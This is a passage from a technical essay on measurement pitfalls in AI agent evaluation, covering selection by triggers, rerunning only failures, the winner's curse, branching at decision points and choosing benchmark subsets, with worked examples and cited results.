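In parts of the paper, Cho and Park claim more than their design can show, including that the metric isolates the "true causal impact" of retrieved knowledge. They are more careful in the limitations section, where they say the metric is neither an unbiased causal effect, because the treated run determines which tasks are counted, nor a score of how well a model uses skills. They call it a "protocol-conditional paired outcome signal", meaning that it describes what happened under one particular set-up. Zhang agrees, and adds that the paper doesn't specify how the shared seed links the decision to search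 in one arm with success in the other. Both selection terms are therefore unknown. The results also come from single-pass coding and mathematics with libraries of nine and eight skills, so they may not carry over to long agent runs.

### Recording the trigger in both arms

A fair comparison is between triggered runs in the treated arm and baseline runs that *would have* triggered. Web companies do this with counterfactual logging, in which the system checks for every user whether the new feature would change anything, but shows the change only to the treated group.

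This works well for agents if the harness, and not the model, decides when the treatment acts. Take a rule that restarts an agent after the same command fails three times. The developer can install the detector in both arms and let it trigger a restart in only one. Until the detector fires, the two arms are the same program, so runs in which it never fires have the same expected contribution in both. The developer can then count a pass only if the run triggered, and subtract:

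$$\Delta=\sum_i w_i\left(\mathbb{E}[s_{1,i}R_{1,i}]-\mathbb{E}[s_{0,i}R_{0,i}]\right),$$

where $R_{0,i}$ records whether the detector fired in the baseline run. In the debugging example, triggered passes make up 20% of all treated runs and 10% of all baseline runs, which gives the correct +10 points. For Zhang's coin, they make up 50% of each and the difference is zero. No division or later scaling by the trigger rate is needed, because the formula counts every task, with zeros for runs that didn't trigger.

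Optional skills are harder, because a baseline agent without a skill library can't open one. Deng, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Zero to Hero*, call the equivalent problem on websites one-sided triggering. A company that adds a button for a new feature can see which treated users click it, but not which control users would have clicked.

Their method predicts it. They assume that the feature has no effect on users who would never activate it, then reweight the control group to resemble the treated users who didn't activate it. The difference between these two groups should be zero apart from noise, so they can use it to remove noise from the overall comparison. In an experiment on 2.5 million users, 5% of the treated group activated the feature. Predictions from 31 facts known before the experiment reduced the variance 125-fold compared with a plain difference in averages, but the difference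 that should have been zero clearly wasn't (p = 10⁻³⁴). Adding two measures of activity during the experiment removed the detectable bias and still reduced the variance 59-fold.

The premise that failed at first, called *principal ignorability*, is that users with the same recorded characteristics have the same expected outcome without the feature, whether or not they would activate it. In the debugging example, no list of task characteristics could make this true, because the tasks are identical and the runs that would trigger are the ones with an early mistake. The developer would have to record the mistake in both arms. Real runs contain many such events, and a developer can't be sure of recording all the ones that matter.

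### Estimating the trigger rate from separate runs

The developer can run the treated agent on each task in a pilot, note where it triggers, and discard the outcomes, instead of predicting which individual runs would trigger. The developer then compares the two arms using new runs of both on the selected tasks. Chance variation in the new runs is independent of the selection, so both selection terms are zero. In Zhang's example, a pilot would select about 250 tasks, and each arm would pass half of them in the new runs, giving a delta of zero. Jarmak's suggestion of testing candidate tasks in a pilot is safe in this form, as long as the pilot runs don't also count as results.

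The scaled estimate can still be wrong. In the debugging example, a single pilot run would select about half of the tasks, and new runs would show the true gain of 10 points on them. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 5 points, half the true gain, because the unselected tasks are just as likely to trigger in later runs and gain just as much. The zero-effect assumption holds only for tasks that never trigger. Five pilot runs would miss a task with a 10% trigger rate 59% of the time, and twenty would miss it 12% of the time. So a 41-turn run without a tool call is weak evidence that the agent never uses the tool on that task.

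Pilot runs are better used to divide the budget among tasks. A developer could run tasks with a high trigger rate more times and the others fewer times, then weight each task's result by its share of the benchmark. Every task stays in the sample, so a low trigger rate affects only how precisely the developer measures the effect on that task.

### Branching at the trigger

A developer can also save the run when the agent asks for a skill and continue two copies, one with the skill loaded and one without. The copies share everything up to that point, including any early mistake. In the debugging example, the copy with the skill would succeed 40% of the time and the copy without it 20%. The agent asks for the skill in half of all runs, so the skill adds 10 percentage points to the overall success rate.

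Each copy has to run to the end because an agent's next action depends on what the previous one did. This rules out the shortcut of replacing only the changed step and keeping the rest of the original log, which would take less compute. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how quickly that shortcut fails when the change is a switch to another model partway through a task. Gonuguntla ran a small and a larger Qwen3 model on SWE-bench Verified, stopped each run 30% and 70% of the way through, rebuilt the workspace in a fresh container by repeating the recorded commands, and continued once with the other model and once with the same model as a control.

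Between 61 and 94% of the later actions changed, depending on the direction and timing of the switch. After an early switch, about three-quarters of the runs differed from the log at the next action, compared with 35% of the controls for the small model and 6% for the larger one. After an early switch from the small model to the larger one, only 3% of the subsequent logged steps described a situation that the new run reached.

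Gonuguntla then used complete logs of each model to predict the results of the switches. The predictions matched the real outcomes in 97 to 100% of cases, but only because almost every run failed. Three switches succeeded after a predicted failure, and two failed after a predicted success. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of these five cases. With so few cases, and with models that solved only 0 to 3% of the tasks, the experiment gives no useful error rate for replay with stronger agents. The evidence that the logged steps stop applying is much stronger because it comes from about 900 runs. A skill might change later actions less than a new model would, but an evaluator would have to check that before relying on replay.

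Branching was reliable, with 99.99% of 11,702 repeated commands returning the same code as in the original run. The same-model controls were necessary because the small model, at temperature zero, departed from its own log in more than 90% of control branches. Without the controls, an evaluator would have blamed the switch for these departures. A task that depends on a live website or another person may be impossible to restore.

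With skills, the developer must also decide what the copy without the skill may do next. If it can ask again two steps later and receive the skill, the comparison measures the effect of a short delay. To measure the effect of going without skills, the developer must have the harness refuse every later skill request too. Because both copies have already seen the skill descriptions, branching leaves out any effect the descriptions had earlier in the run.

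### Randomising at the trigger

The harness doesn't need to restore a run if it chooses between the options at random at the decision point and lets the run continue. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) did this with reviews of an agent's tool calls. Each time a customer-service agent in τ-bench proposed a call, the harness chose at random, with equal probability, whether to execute it directly or first send it to GPT-6 Luna, a stronger model that could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information.

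Selecting by events in the run doesn't bias the estimate in this design, because the event comes before the treatment. An evaluator can keep only the moments when the agent proposed cancelling an order, however badly the run was going, because the later coin toss randomly assigns each one to review or direct execution. Sawarni and colleagues compare the final outcomes after each option and use predictions from the run so far to reduce noise. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the probability of review is known exactly.

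They distinguish three effects of a review:

- the effect of reviewing this call if later calls continue to be reviewed at random;
- the effect of reviewing this call if no later call is reviewed;
- the effect of a policy that reviews every call of one type throughout the run, compared with never reviewing.

Only the policy effect measures the gain on a whole benchmark, and the effects of single decisions don't add up to it. Suppose an agent makes one error that either of two reviews would catch, and catching it adds 10 points. Each review adds 10 points on its own, but both together also add 10. Multiplying the average effect per review by the number of reviews would give 20, because it counts the same correction twice.

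Estimating the policy effect from randomised runs requires a model of how a review's effect depends on what has already happened in the run. Sawarni and colleagues checked their model by running nine policies directly, 456 times each, with GPT-5 nano as the agent. The model and the direct runs both gave a positive effect for all nine policies, and the direct estimate fell inside the model's 95% interval for eight of them. This is good support for the method on these tasks, but a developer considering only one policy might as well run that policy directly.

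The design is more useful for finding where a treatment helps. In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone environment, reviewing calls about time and calculations changed GPT-5 nano's score by +1.8 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Within that group, reviewing calls to the tool that builds a timestamp added 6.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 12.6. The intervals don't account for there being 49 such groups, so the timestamp result is a hypothesis to test in new runs. The agents were small models, and stronger ones may gain less from review.

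Applying this to skills would mean randomly granting or refusing each request the agent makes to open one. A call that skips review can simply run, but refusing a request for a skill is itself a treatment that can change the agent's behavior. The agent may waste steps trying again, so part of the skill's measured benefit could come from avoiding the refusal. The harness could prevent this by removing the refused request from the agent's history before the agent continues.

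### Having a skill library and using it

Branching and randomising measure the effect of using a skill at a particular moment. They don't measure the full-benchmark effect of having the library installed, whether or not the agent opens a skill.

We can also define the effect of having the library for only the runs that would open a skill if they had it. Statisticians call this kind of grouping *principal stratification*. It sorts units by what they would do under each arm instead of what they actually did. In the training-course trial described earlier, compliers are people who would attend only if offered a place, and never-takers are people who wouldn't attend either way. Under the exclusion restriction, the offer affects only the compliers' outcomes, so dividing the overall effect by the compliers' share gives the average effect on them.

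In the running example, the agent opened a skill in 70 of 500 runs and the net gain was 15 tasks, so the average gain for those runs would be 15/70, or +21.4 points. The filtered comparison at the start of the section gave +25.7 for the same runs. The two figures would agree in expectation only if there were no selection by luck and the library had no effect on runs that opened no skill. The +21.4 also adds no information about the benchmark, because the calculation started from the overall effect of +3.0, and multiplying by the 14% trigger rate returns that number.

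Whether an agent opens a skill can vary between runs of the same task, so the compliers here are runs rather than tasks. A baseline run is a complier only if the agent would have opened a skill with the library installed, which depends on how the evaluator matches the randomness in the two arms. Zhang found no study of tools or skills that had developed a run-level definition of compliers and a way to estimate the effect from it.

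A developer deciding whether to install the library doesn't need an estimate of the effect of using a skill. The comparison on all 100 eligible tasks, including the 30 where the agent opened nothing, already measures the effect of having the library. The effect of using a skill matters for deciding when an agent that already has the library should open one. Zhang describes SkillApt, a system that makes this decision. It loaded a skill on 31.5% of tasks instead of all of them, and accuracy stayed at 83.8%. The skipped loads had therefore brought no net gain in accuracy on those tasks, but this comparison doesn't show whether the agent would have done as well with no library.

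## Selecting tasks by earlier failures or earlier gains

To save runs, a developer may test the skill library only on tasks that the baseline failed, since the library can't improve the result on a task that already passes. Luck in the baseline run affects which tasks are selected, and that is enough to make a useless library look good. Luck in the treated run doesn't affect the selection, unlike with triggers, because the developer picks the tasks before the treated agent starts.

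Suppose that the baseline always solves 200 of the 500 tasks, solves another 200 half the time, and never solves the other 100. A typical first pass, and a second pass by the same agent, would go as follows:

| How often the agent solves the task | Tasks | First pass: solved | First pass: failed | Failures solved on a rerun | Successes lost on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always** | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
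| **Half the time** | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| **Never** | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | 500 | 300 | 200 | 50 | 50 |

The developer reruns the 200 failures with a library that does nothing, and 50 of them pass. Adding the 300 earlier successes gives 350 solved tasks, so the success rate appears to rise from 60% to 70%. The developer sees no reason to rerun those 300 tasks, but if they had been rerun, 50 of them would have failed and the total would have returned to 300.

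Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. A group picked for its bad results will usually do better next time without any help, because the bad results were partly bad luck. Pairing doesn't correct for this, since only tasks the baseline failed were selected and its score on each is therefore zero. The paired delta on the 200 failures is +25 points, and multiplying it by their 40% share of the benchmark gives the same false +10.

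The developer's error amounts to giving the agent a second attempt at every task it failed. The unchanged baseline would also score 70% if one success in two attempts counted as solving a task.

### How large the false gain can be

If the runs are independent, task $i$ enters the comparison with probability $1-\mu_{0,i}$, and the treated agent then solves it with probability $\mu_{1,i}$. The expected apparent gain is therefore

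$$\sum_i w_i(1-\mu_{0,i})\,\mu_{1,i}=\Delta+\sum_i w_i\,\mu_{0,i}(1-\mu_{1,i}).$$

The last sum is the expected share of regressions. Rerunning only the failures misses these regressions, so it overstates the full-benchmark effect by exactly that share. In the running example, the library had 25 gains and 10 regressions on its 100 eligible tasks. A developer who ran only the 60 tasks that the baseline failed would have found the 25 gains and reported +5 points instead of +3.

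For a useless treatment, the two success rates are equal and the whole apparent gain is false:

$$\text{false gain}=\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(1-\mu_i).$$

A task that the agent always or never solves adds nothing to this sum. A task with a 90% success rate adds 0.09 times its weight, and one with a 50% rate adds 0.25 times its weight, the maximum. The false gain is therefore at most a quarter of the weight of the uncertain tasks. If all 500 tasks had a 60% success rate, the benchmark score would still be 60%, but the false gain would be 24 points instead of 10.

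Calculating the false gain for a real agent requires repeated runs. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran two open-weight models eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and published counts of tasks by number of successes. If an agent solved a task in $k$ of eight runs, the share of ordered pairs of runs in which the first failed and the second passed is $k(8-k)/56$. Averaging this share over the tasks gives an unbiased estimate of the false gain.

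Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran an unchanged agent built on Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, eight times on 128 coding tasks. Nguyen puts the standard deviation of the agent's total at 5.2 solved runs per 512-run session, which implies a false gain of about 5.3 points.

| Model | Score | Tasks never solved | Tasks always solved | Tasks in between | False gain |
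|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.6-27B** | 68.3% | 28 of 150 | 77 | 45 | 5.4 points |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 34.0% | 65 of 150 | 14 | 71 | 9.5 points |
| **Gemma 4 E4B** | 19.5% | 83 of 128 | 10 | 35 | 5.3 points |

The models consistently solve or consistently fail most tasks, so the false gains are well below the roughly 22 points that the two Qwen models would have if every task were equally uncertain. The smaller Qwen model has the larger false gain on the same tasks because it solves more of them only some of the time. These are small models, and a stronger agent will have a different distribution of solve rates across tasks. An agent that scores 95% can't have a false gain above 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75 points.

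Even an apparent gain of 5 points would mislead most developers. Nguyen requires a gain of at least 3.45 points before accepting a change to the Gemma agent. If Nguyen tested a change only on the tasks the baseline failed, the expected gain would meet that threshold even if the change did nothing.

### Charging a repair rule for the successes it breaks

In real use, nobody knows in advance which runs will fail. Treatments meant to repair failing runs, such as a restart rule or a critic (a second model that monitors the agent and interrupts it when it predicts a failure), will therefore also interrupt some runs that would have succeeded. Yet testing on failures seems most natural for these treatments.

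Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the trade-off with three rates. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the baseline fails, $r$ the share of those that the intervention recovers, and $d$ the share of the baseline's successes that it disrupts. The change in the success rate is

$$\Delta=p\,r-(1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if $p>d/(r+d)$. Rerunning the failures measures $p\,r$ and leaves out the rest.

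They trained a small critic to predict failure from the steps of a run. On held-out examples it reached an AUROC of 0.94, so it gave a failing example a higher risk than a successful one 94% of the time. In one version of the intervention, the harness undid the agent's last action whenever the predicted risk exceeded 60%, and let the agent try again. The table gives the results, with changes in points, on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several documents.

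| Agent | Baseline score | Critic used only on baseline failures | Critic used on all tasks | Better of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen-3-8B** | 57.0% | +7.7 | −2.3 | +11.0 |
| **GLM-4.7** | 70.3% | +4.7 | −1.6 | +6.7 |
| **MiniMax-M2.1** | 64.0% | +4.0 | −25.5 | +11.0 |

With MiniMax-M2.1, a developer who tested the critic only on the baseline's failures would have reported a gain of 4 points for a change that lowers the overall score by about 26. The critic did recover some of those failures, but it also caused failures on tasks the baseline had solved, losing 29.5 points.

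The recoveries aren't good evidence of repair either. The last column gives the gain from running each task twice and counting it as solved if either run succeeds. This gain is larger than the critic's in every row, so a second attempt could account for all the recoveries.

The critic could predict well and still do harm because AUROC measures how well it ranks runs, not how an agent reacts to an interruption. Nearly all the losses came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs where the agent was about to succeed. After one action was undone, the agent often abandoned a correct answer and started an unnecessary search. Qwen-3-8B scored 49.0% when interrupted at random as often as the critic interrupted it, compared with 51.0% with the critic in the same test and 57.0% without interruptions. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from interrupting the agent at all.

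Interruptions do less harm when the baseline rarely succeeds. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of a 50-task pilot. The estimated recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate 56%, so the critic should help if the baseline fails more than 82% of the time. The formula predicts a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points, and the best version of the critic gained 2.8 points on the full set of 202 tasks. The predicted sign was correct but could easily have been wrong, because the pilot had only about five successes per pass for estimating the disruption rate.

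Shen and colleagues had the same problem with restarts. They saved failed runs at many points, continued several times from each point, and looked for the point where restarting would do better than continuing. They estimate that restarting at that point raises expected success from 44% to 57% on the affected tasks. Because they measured only failed runs, this estimate assumes that the rule never restarts a run that would have succeeded, which sets $d$ to zero in the notation above.

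For another rule, which restarts a run at the first mistake a judge model finds in its log, they could include the harm to successful runs. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs, and each of those restarts lowered expected success by 46 points. With these losses included, the rule lowered success by 4 points under one judge and 7 under the other.

A repair rule also combines a decision about when to act with the help it gives the agent. Zhang and Chang describe a test of Outcome Monitors, a system that warns the agent of a fault and supplies information for recovering from it. The completion rate was 0.88 points higher with the original timing than with the same number of warnings issued at other moments, with an interval from −4.39 to 6.14. The detectable gain therefore seems to come from the recovery information, although the interval is wide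 enough that the detector's timing could also help.

### Choosing the best result

Luck also enters when a developer tries several changes and reports the one with the largest gain. That gain usually comes partly from a real improvement and partly from luck, and only the real improvement will carry over to a new run. This is often called the *winner's curse*.

Nguyen recorded three complete cases. In each, Nguyen ran the baseline and several variants twice on 48 tasks, took the variant with the most solved runs, and tested it against the baseline on different tasks. Nguyen also worked out how far ahead the best variant would be on average if none of them differed from the baseline:

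| Variants tried | Lead of the best variant | Expected lead if all were equal | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +6.2 points | +2.4 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.0 | +1.2 | −0.39 |
| 2 | +5.2 | +1.2 | +4.10 |

Two of the three leads disappeared. Most of the third remained, but its p-value of 0.04 missed Nguyen's significance threshold of 0.025. In the first case, all five variants beat the baseline, but this is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears, because all five were compared with the same baseline result, which happened to be the lowest of the three Nguyen obtained on those tasks.

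The critic's gain on ALFWorld is a milder example. The reported gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.014) comes from the best of four versions of the intervention. The other three gained 2.1, 2.0 and 1.1 points. Since all four versions improved the score, the critic probably does help a little there, but multiplying the p-value by four to account for picking the best version gives 0.056.

In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) deliberately report maxima to show where each benchmark has room for improvement. They ran about 720,000 trajectories that combined four models with different skills, harnesses and budgets. For each benchmark, they give the largest gain from any of three skills, the largest from any of three richer harnesses, the largest from either of two larger budgets, and the gap between the best and worst of the four models.

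Suppose each average has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the choice of skill or model has no effect. The best of three skills would still beat the baseline by 1.7 points on average, and the average gap between the best and worst of four models would be 4.1 points. This difference is one reason the columns aren't comparable, as Jin and colleagues warn. Noise of that size would matter for the 2.67-point maximum for budget on a mathematics benchmark, but it can't explain the 48-point maximum for harnesses on Amazon SOP, a test of following procedures.

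Choosing tasks after seeing the results can distort results more than choosing among variants. Nguyen simulated a useless change under an acceptance rule that required a minimum gain, statistical significance and improvement in several repositories. The change passed less than 2% of the time on a panel of 72 tasks and at most 0.5% of the time on a panel of 200. When the developer could drop the worst tasks after seeing the outcomes, the change passed 32% of the time on the small panel and 41% on the large one, because the large panel gave the developer more tasks to drop.

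A real gain on a subset can still mislead about the whole benchmark. In Jin and colleagues' mathematics benchmark, one learned skill raised Sonnet 5's score by 6.60 points on the 53 questions whose correct answer was a recurring option, and lowered it by 4.93 points on the other 71. The average effect across all 124 questions was almost exactly zero. A developer who noticed the gain, kept only those 53 questions and assumed no effect on the rest would report a benchmark-wide gain of 6.60 × 53/124, or 2.8 points.

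### Pairs chosen because the skills had helped

The 21-point drop that Song and Wei measured in a crowded skill library also depends on selection by gains. According to Zhang, they kept only task-model pairs in which every skill had added at least 4 points. This selection makes sense for testing whether a crowded library can hide a useful skill, because the skill must be useful to begin with. But it creates two problems for applying the 21-point figure elsewhere.

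The first is regression to the mean. The tasks came from *SkillsBench*, whose own protocol has three runs per condition. With three runs, the measured gain on a pair moves in steps of 33 points, so a 4-point threshold admits any pair with at least one extra success. A useless skill on a task that the model solves half the time would pass the threshold with probability 34%, and the pairs that pass would show an average success rate of 73% with the skill. In new runs, that average would fall back to 50%, a drop of 23 points with no change to the library.

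Real skills in *SkillsBench* produce large real gains, so luck should account for much less than that. Some of the 21 points are regression to the mean if the starting score came from the same runs that selected the pairs, but none are if Song and Wei got that score by running the small library again after choosing the pairs.

The other problem would remain even with perfect measurements. Pairs in which every skill helps can lose the most when the agent stops finding the skills. Hiding skills that did nothing doesn't lower the score, and hiding skills that did harm may raise it. The 21-point loss therefore can't stand for the average effect of a crowded library over all tasks and models.

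Other evidence supports the direction of the result. *Skill-Use* (2026) placed the skill a task needed among 0, 9, 19 or 29 randomly chosen others. Agents usually opened the right skill when it was the only one, and did so less often when there were ten. The rate changed little with 20 or 30. In most of the misses, the agent opened no skill. The experiment measured whether agents opened the right skill, so we can't tell from it how many tasks they would fail by missing it.

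### Fresh runs and what they cost

One remedy is to rerun the baseline on the earlier failures too. In the first example, the baseline would also solve about 50 of the 200 tasks on the rerun, and the false gain would disappear. This doubles the number of new runs and still doesn't measure the treatment's effect on the 300 earlier successes.

Adding a random sample of the successes fixes both problems. The developer can keep the original baseline results, because chance lowered them on the failures and raised them on the successes, and these effects average out over the whole first pass. To estimate the net gain, the developer counts the gains among the failures as a share of the benchmark, then subtracts the regression rate in the sample multiplied by the successes' share of the benchmark.

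To compare the designs, suppose a library raises the success rate from 50% to 70% on the 200 uncertain tasks and lowers it from 100% to 95% on the 200 that the baseline always solves. The library gains 40 tasks and loses 10, so its true effect on the whole benchmark is +6 points.

| New runs after one baseline pass | Number of runs | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Treated agent on the 200 failures | 200 | +14 points |
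| Both arms on the 200 failures | 400 | +4 |
| Treated agent on the 200 failures and 60 of the 300 successes | 260 | +6 |
| Treated agent on all 500 tasks | 500 | +6 |

The second design misses improvement on tasks that the baseline solves only sometimes but happened to pass the first time, as well as damage to tasks that it always solves. The third design is right on average and costs little more than half as much as a full pass. It is less precise, however, because sampling 60 of the 300 successes adds a standard error of about 2.4 points. It may still reveal a large loss like the one with MiniMax-M2.1, but not a small one.

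Sometimes a developer is interested only in tasks the agent can't do. One failure is weak evidence that the agent can't do a task. Among the Gemma agent's failures, about 6.6% would pass on a rerun by luck. Nguyen also had 83 tasks that the agent had failed eight times in a row, and two modified versions of the agent solved them in only 10 of 664 runs, or 1.5%. Selecting tasks with eight failures therefore greatly reduces the effect of luck, but running a 500-task benchmark eight times takes 4,000 runs. Some tasks that the agent can occasionally solve will still be selected, because an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task fails it eight times in a row 43% of the time.

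Comparing kinds of failure can also help separate repair from luck without new baseline runs. Jin and colleagues sorted Qwen3.5-9B's failures by whether the log showed an error, then reran the tasks with a harness that reports errors to the agent and allows retries. On SQuAD, a set of reading questions, the new harness rescued 76.9% of the failures with a visible error and 1.3% of the others. If luck explained most of the rescues, we'd expect a much higher rate in the second group. On spreadsheet tasks the rates were 21.5% and 17.4%, so most of those rescues may have had little to do with the error messages. The two groups contain different tasks, so this comparison is suggestive at best, and it leaves out earlier successes.

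The remedy for the winner's curse is to choose on one set of runs and estimate on another. Shen and colleagues did this for their restart rule. They had picked points where they estimated that restarting was better than continuing, which favours points where they overestimated the value of restarting or underestimated that of continuing. In 240 fresh restarts, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a predicted 45%. The interval for this shortfall includes zero, but selection would produce a shortfall in this direction. Restarting still looks clearly better than continuing, whose value they estimated at 26%. But they didn't measure the 26% again after choosing the points, and it is probably too low for the same reason that the 45% was too high.

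Fresh runs on the same tasks remove the luck of individual runs, but the winning variant may still happen to suit those tasks. Checking for that requires new tasks as well. Nguyen's programmes used new tasks, and each took between 1,152 and 1,402 runs, most of them in the final comparison for the first two variants that reached 128 new tasks. Making the initial screen precise enough to rank the variants would have taken about 830 runs per arm instead of 96. With a small model on one graphics card, each programme took only three to five hours, and unused tasks were scarcer than computing time. By the end, Nguyen's experiments had used 479 of the 579 validated tasks, and 68 of the remaining 100 came from a single repository.

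## Using a small set of tasks to stand for the whole benchmark

Some treatments can affect every task. If the developer rewrites the agent's system prompt, all 500 tasks are eligible, and the only reason to run 100 of them is to save money. Coverage is 100%, so the paired delta on those 100 tasks directly estimates the full-benchmark effect, provided the choice of tasks doesn't favour large or small gains.

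Most published methods for shrinking a benchmark have a different aim. They try to reproduce an agent's score, or the order of agents on a leaderboard, and a subset can do either well while misstating the difference between two arms. For equally weighted tasks, the main options compare as follows:

| Selection | Tasks in the subset | What it aims to preserve | Plain paired delta |
|---|---|---|---|
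| **Random** | Every task has the same chance | Scores and differences, on average | Unbiased |
| **Stratified** | A random draw from each difficulty level or task type, in proportion to its size | The same, with less luck in the mix of tasks | Unbiased |
| **Mid-difficulty** | Tasks that past agents solved about half the time | Ranking | Often too large |
| **Optimised** | The set that best reproduces past agents' results | Past agents' scores, sometimes the gaps between them | Unknown for a new treatment |

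### Random and optimised subsets

Random selection is hard to beat. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared selection methods on 70 benchmarks, ten of them for agents. On the agent benchmarks, random subsets with 20% of the tasks were off from the full score by 3.65 points on average. Two established methods, tinyBenchmarks and Anchor Points, which pick tasks by clustering past results, were off by 3.80 and 7.19 points. The paper's own method, BestRand, was off by 3.14 points. It draws many random subsets and keeps the one on which a few cheap models score closest to their average over a larger pool of tasks.

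Most random subsets give small errors, but a few are much easier or harder than the benchmark. Ling and colleagues attribute these large errors to the similarity of current models, which tend to fail on the same tasks, so an easy subset raises all their scores together. Pairing the arms on the same tasks removes the error they share. If the arms have equal variances, a correlation of 0.9 and no run-to-run variation, as Miller assumes, the error in their difference has a fifth of the variance of the error in one score. BestRand mainly reduces the shared error, so it is probably less useful to a developer comparing two arms than to someone who needs a score.

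Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Speedrun*, made a similar comparison on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. They had results for nine agents on 295 tasks. For each agent in turn, they chose 32 tasks using only the other eight agents' results, then estimated the remaining agent's full score:

| Method | Mean error with 32 tasks |
|---|---|
| **Optimised (energy distance)** | 4.42 points |
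| **Random within difficulty levels** | 5.08 |
| **Random** | 5.95 |
| **Ability model fitted to past results** | 8.08 |

The optimised method represents each task by the past agents' scores on it, then searches for a subset with the same mix of score patterns as the full benchmark. It beats stratified random selection by only 0.66 points, and its accuracy is erratic. With 50 tasks, the size Aggarwal and colleagues adopted, its error in the partial-credit score was 2.16 points, compared with 4.02 for stratified random selection. But its error was 4.36 points with 49 tasks and 4.21 with 51. Adding or removing one task shouldn't double the error, so the 2.16 is probably partly luck.

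They also had a coding agent search for better selection methods, using six models' results on a harder version of the benchmark. Over 34 candidates, the error on those six models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent did not have, the error rose from 3.90 points to 4.00. This is the winner's curse again, here affecting the choice of selection method rather than the choice of treatment.

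An optimiser can also choose tasks that preserve differences between scores. *ChartAct* (2026), a benchmark of chart understanding, uses a 300-task subset that minimises a weighted sum of four mismatches with the full set: pilot models' accuracy, the gaps between each pair of pilot models, difficulty, and the mix of chart types. Matching the gaps comes closest to what the developer needs. But the tasks on which two models differ may not be the tasks that a new prompt affects for one model, so a subset that preserves the gap between models may not preserve the effect of the prompt.

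### Small differences need many tasks

A subset that orders a whole leaderboard correctly may still be too small to compare two similar agents. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how far apart two language models had to be for a subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, no selection method reached that rate for models 3.5 points apart. Ranking close pairs often took as many as 250 questions, where random selection did about as well as the specialised methods.

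*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) replayed published results for pairs of agent leaderboard entries as if the evaluator had stopped early. A statistical rule then either picked the better agent or left the comparison undecided. Huang counted a share of the tasks as enough if the rule contradicted the full benchmark at most 5% of the time, almost always had a proportionate sample of every task group before deciding, and left at most 25% of comparisons undecided. AppWorld, in which agents operate apps, needed 15% of its tasks, tau-bench needed 25% and SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. With a quarter of SWE-bench Verified's tasks, the rule rarely contradicted the full benchmark, but it left 94% of comparisons undecided.

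Running the cheapest tasks first made the results worse. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much as the full set, but it always under-represented at least one service domain. When Huang required a verdict from those tasks, it was wrong in four of the five cases where one agent led by more than 5 points on the full benchmark.

### Keeping only tasks of middling difficulty

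*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* proposes a simpler rule of keeping only the tasks that past agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time. The study covers eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds (also called harnesses) and more than 70 model configurations. On the seven benchmarks with enough such tasks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The eighth, SciCode, had only four of its 65 tasks in that range.

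The small task sets predicted agents' rankings much better than their scores. The study tested several selection methods on agents left out of the selection data. With the best method for each benchmark, the average rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 however the study divided the agents. The $R^2$ for predicted scores, which is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.90 with one agent left out, 0.65 with a whole scaffold left out, and 0.54 with a random fifth of the agents left out.

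Averaged over all the tests, mid-difficulty selection had a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.88 for an even sample across difficulty levels, 0.82 for random selection and 0.64 for the hardest tasks. Its advantage over random selection was large on the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web (0.92 against 0.81) but absent on Terminal-Bench, where both reached 0.98.

The study recommends reporting rankings from such a subset rather than raw scores. Raw gains have the same problem as raw scores, because the difference between two subset scores is still not on the full benchmark's scale.

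### Why middling tasks exaggerate a gain

The reason comes from *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for designing exams. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each agent has an ability $\theta$, each task has a difficulty $\beta$, and the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

Suppose the new prompt raises the agent's ability by 0.4, and the benchmark has 200 easy tasks, 100 middling ones and 200 hard ones:

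| Tasks | Number | Baseline success rate | With the new prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 200 | 95% | 96.6% | +1.6 points |
| **Middling** | 100 | 50% | 59.9% | +9.9 |
| **Hard** | 200 | 5% | 7.3% | +2.3 |
| **All** | 500 | 50% | 53.5% | +3.5 |

A developer who runs only the middling tasks would measure a gain of +9.9 points on average, nearly three times the full-benchmark effect. If the developer assumes that the other tasks gain nothing, the estimate for the whole benchmark is 0.2 × 9.9 = +2.0 points, which is too small. The baseline scores 50% on both the middling tasks and the whole benchmark, so checking that the subset reproduces the baseline's full-benchmark score would not reveal that the subset overstates the gain.

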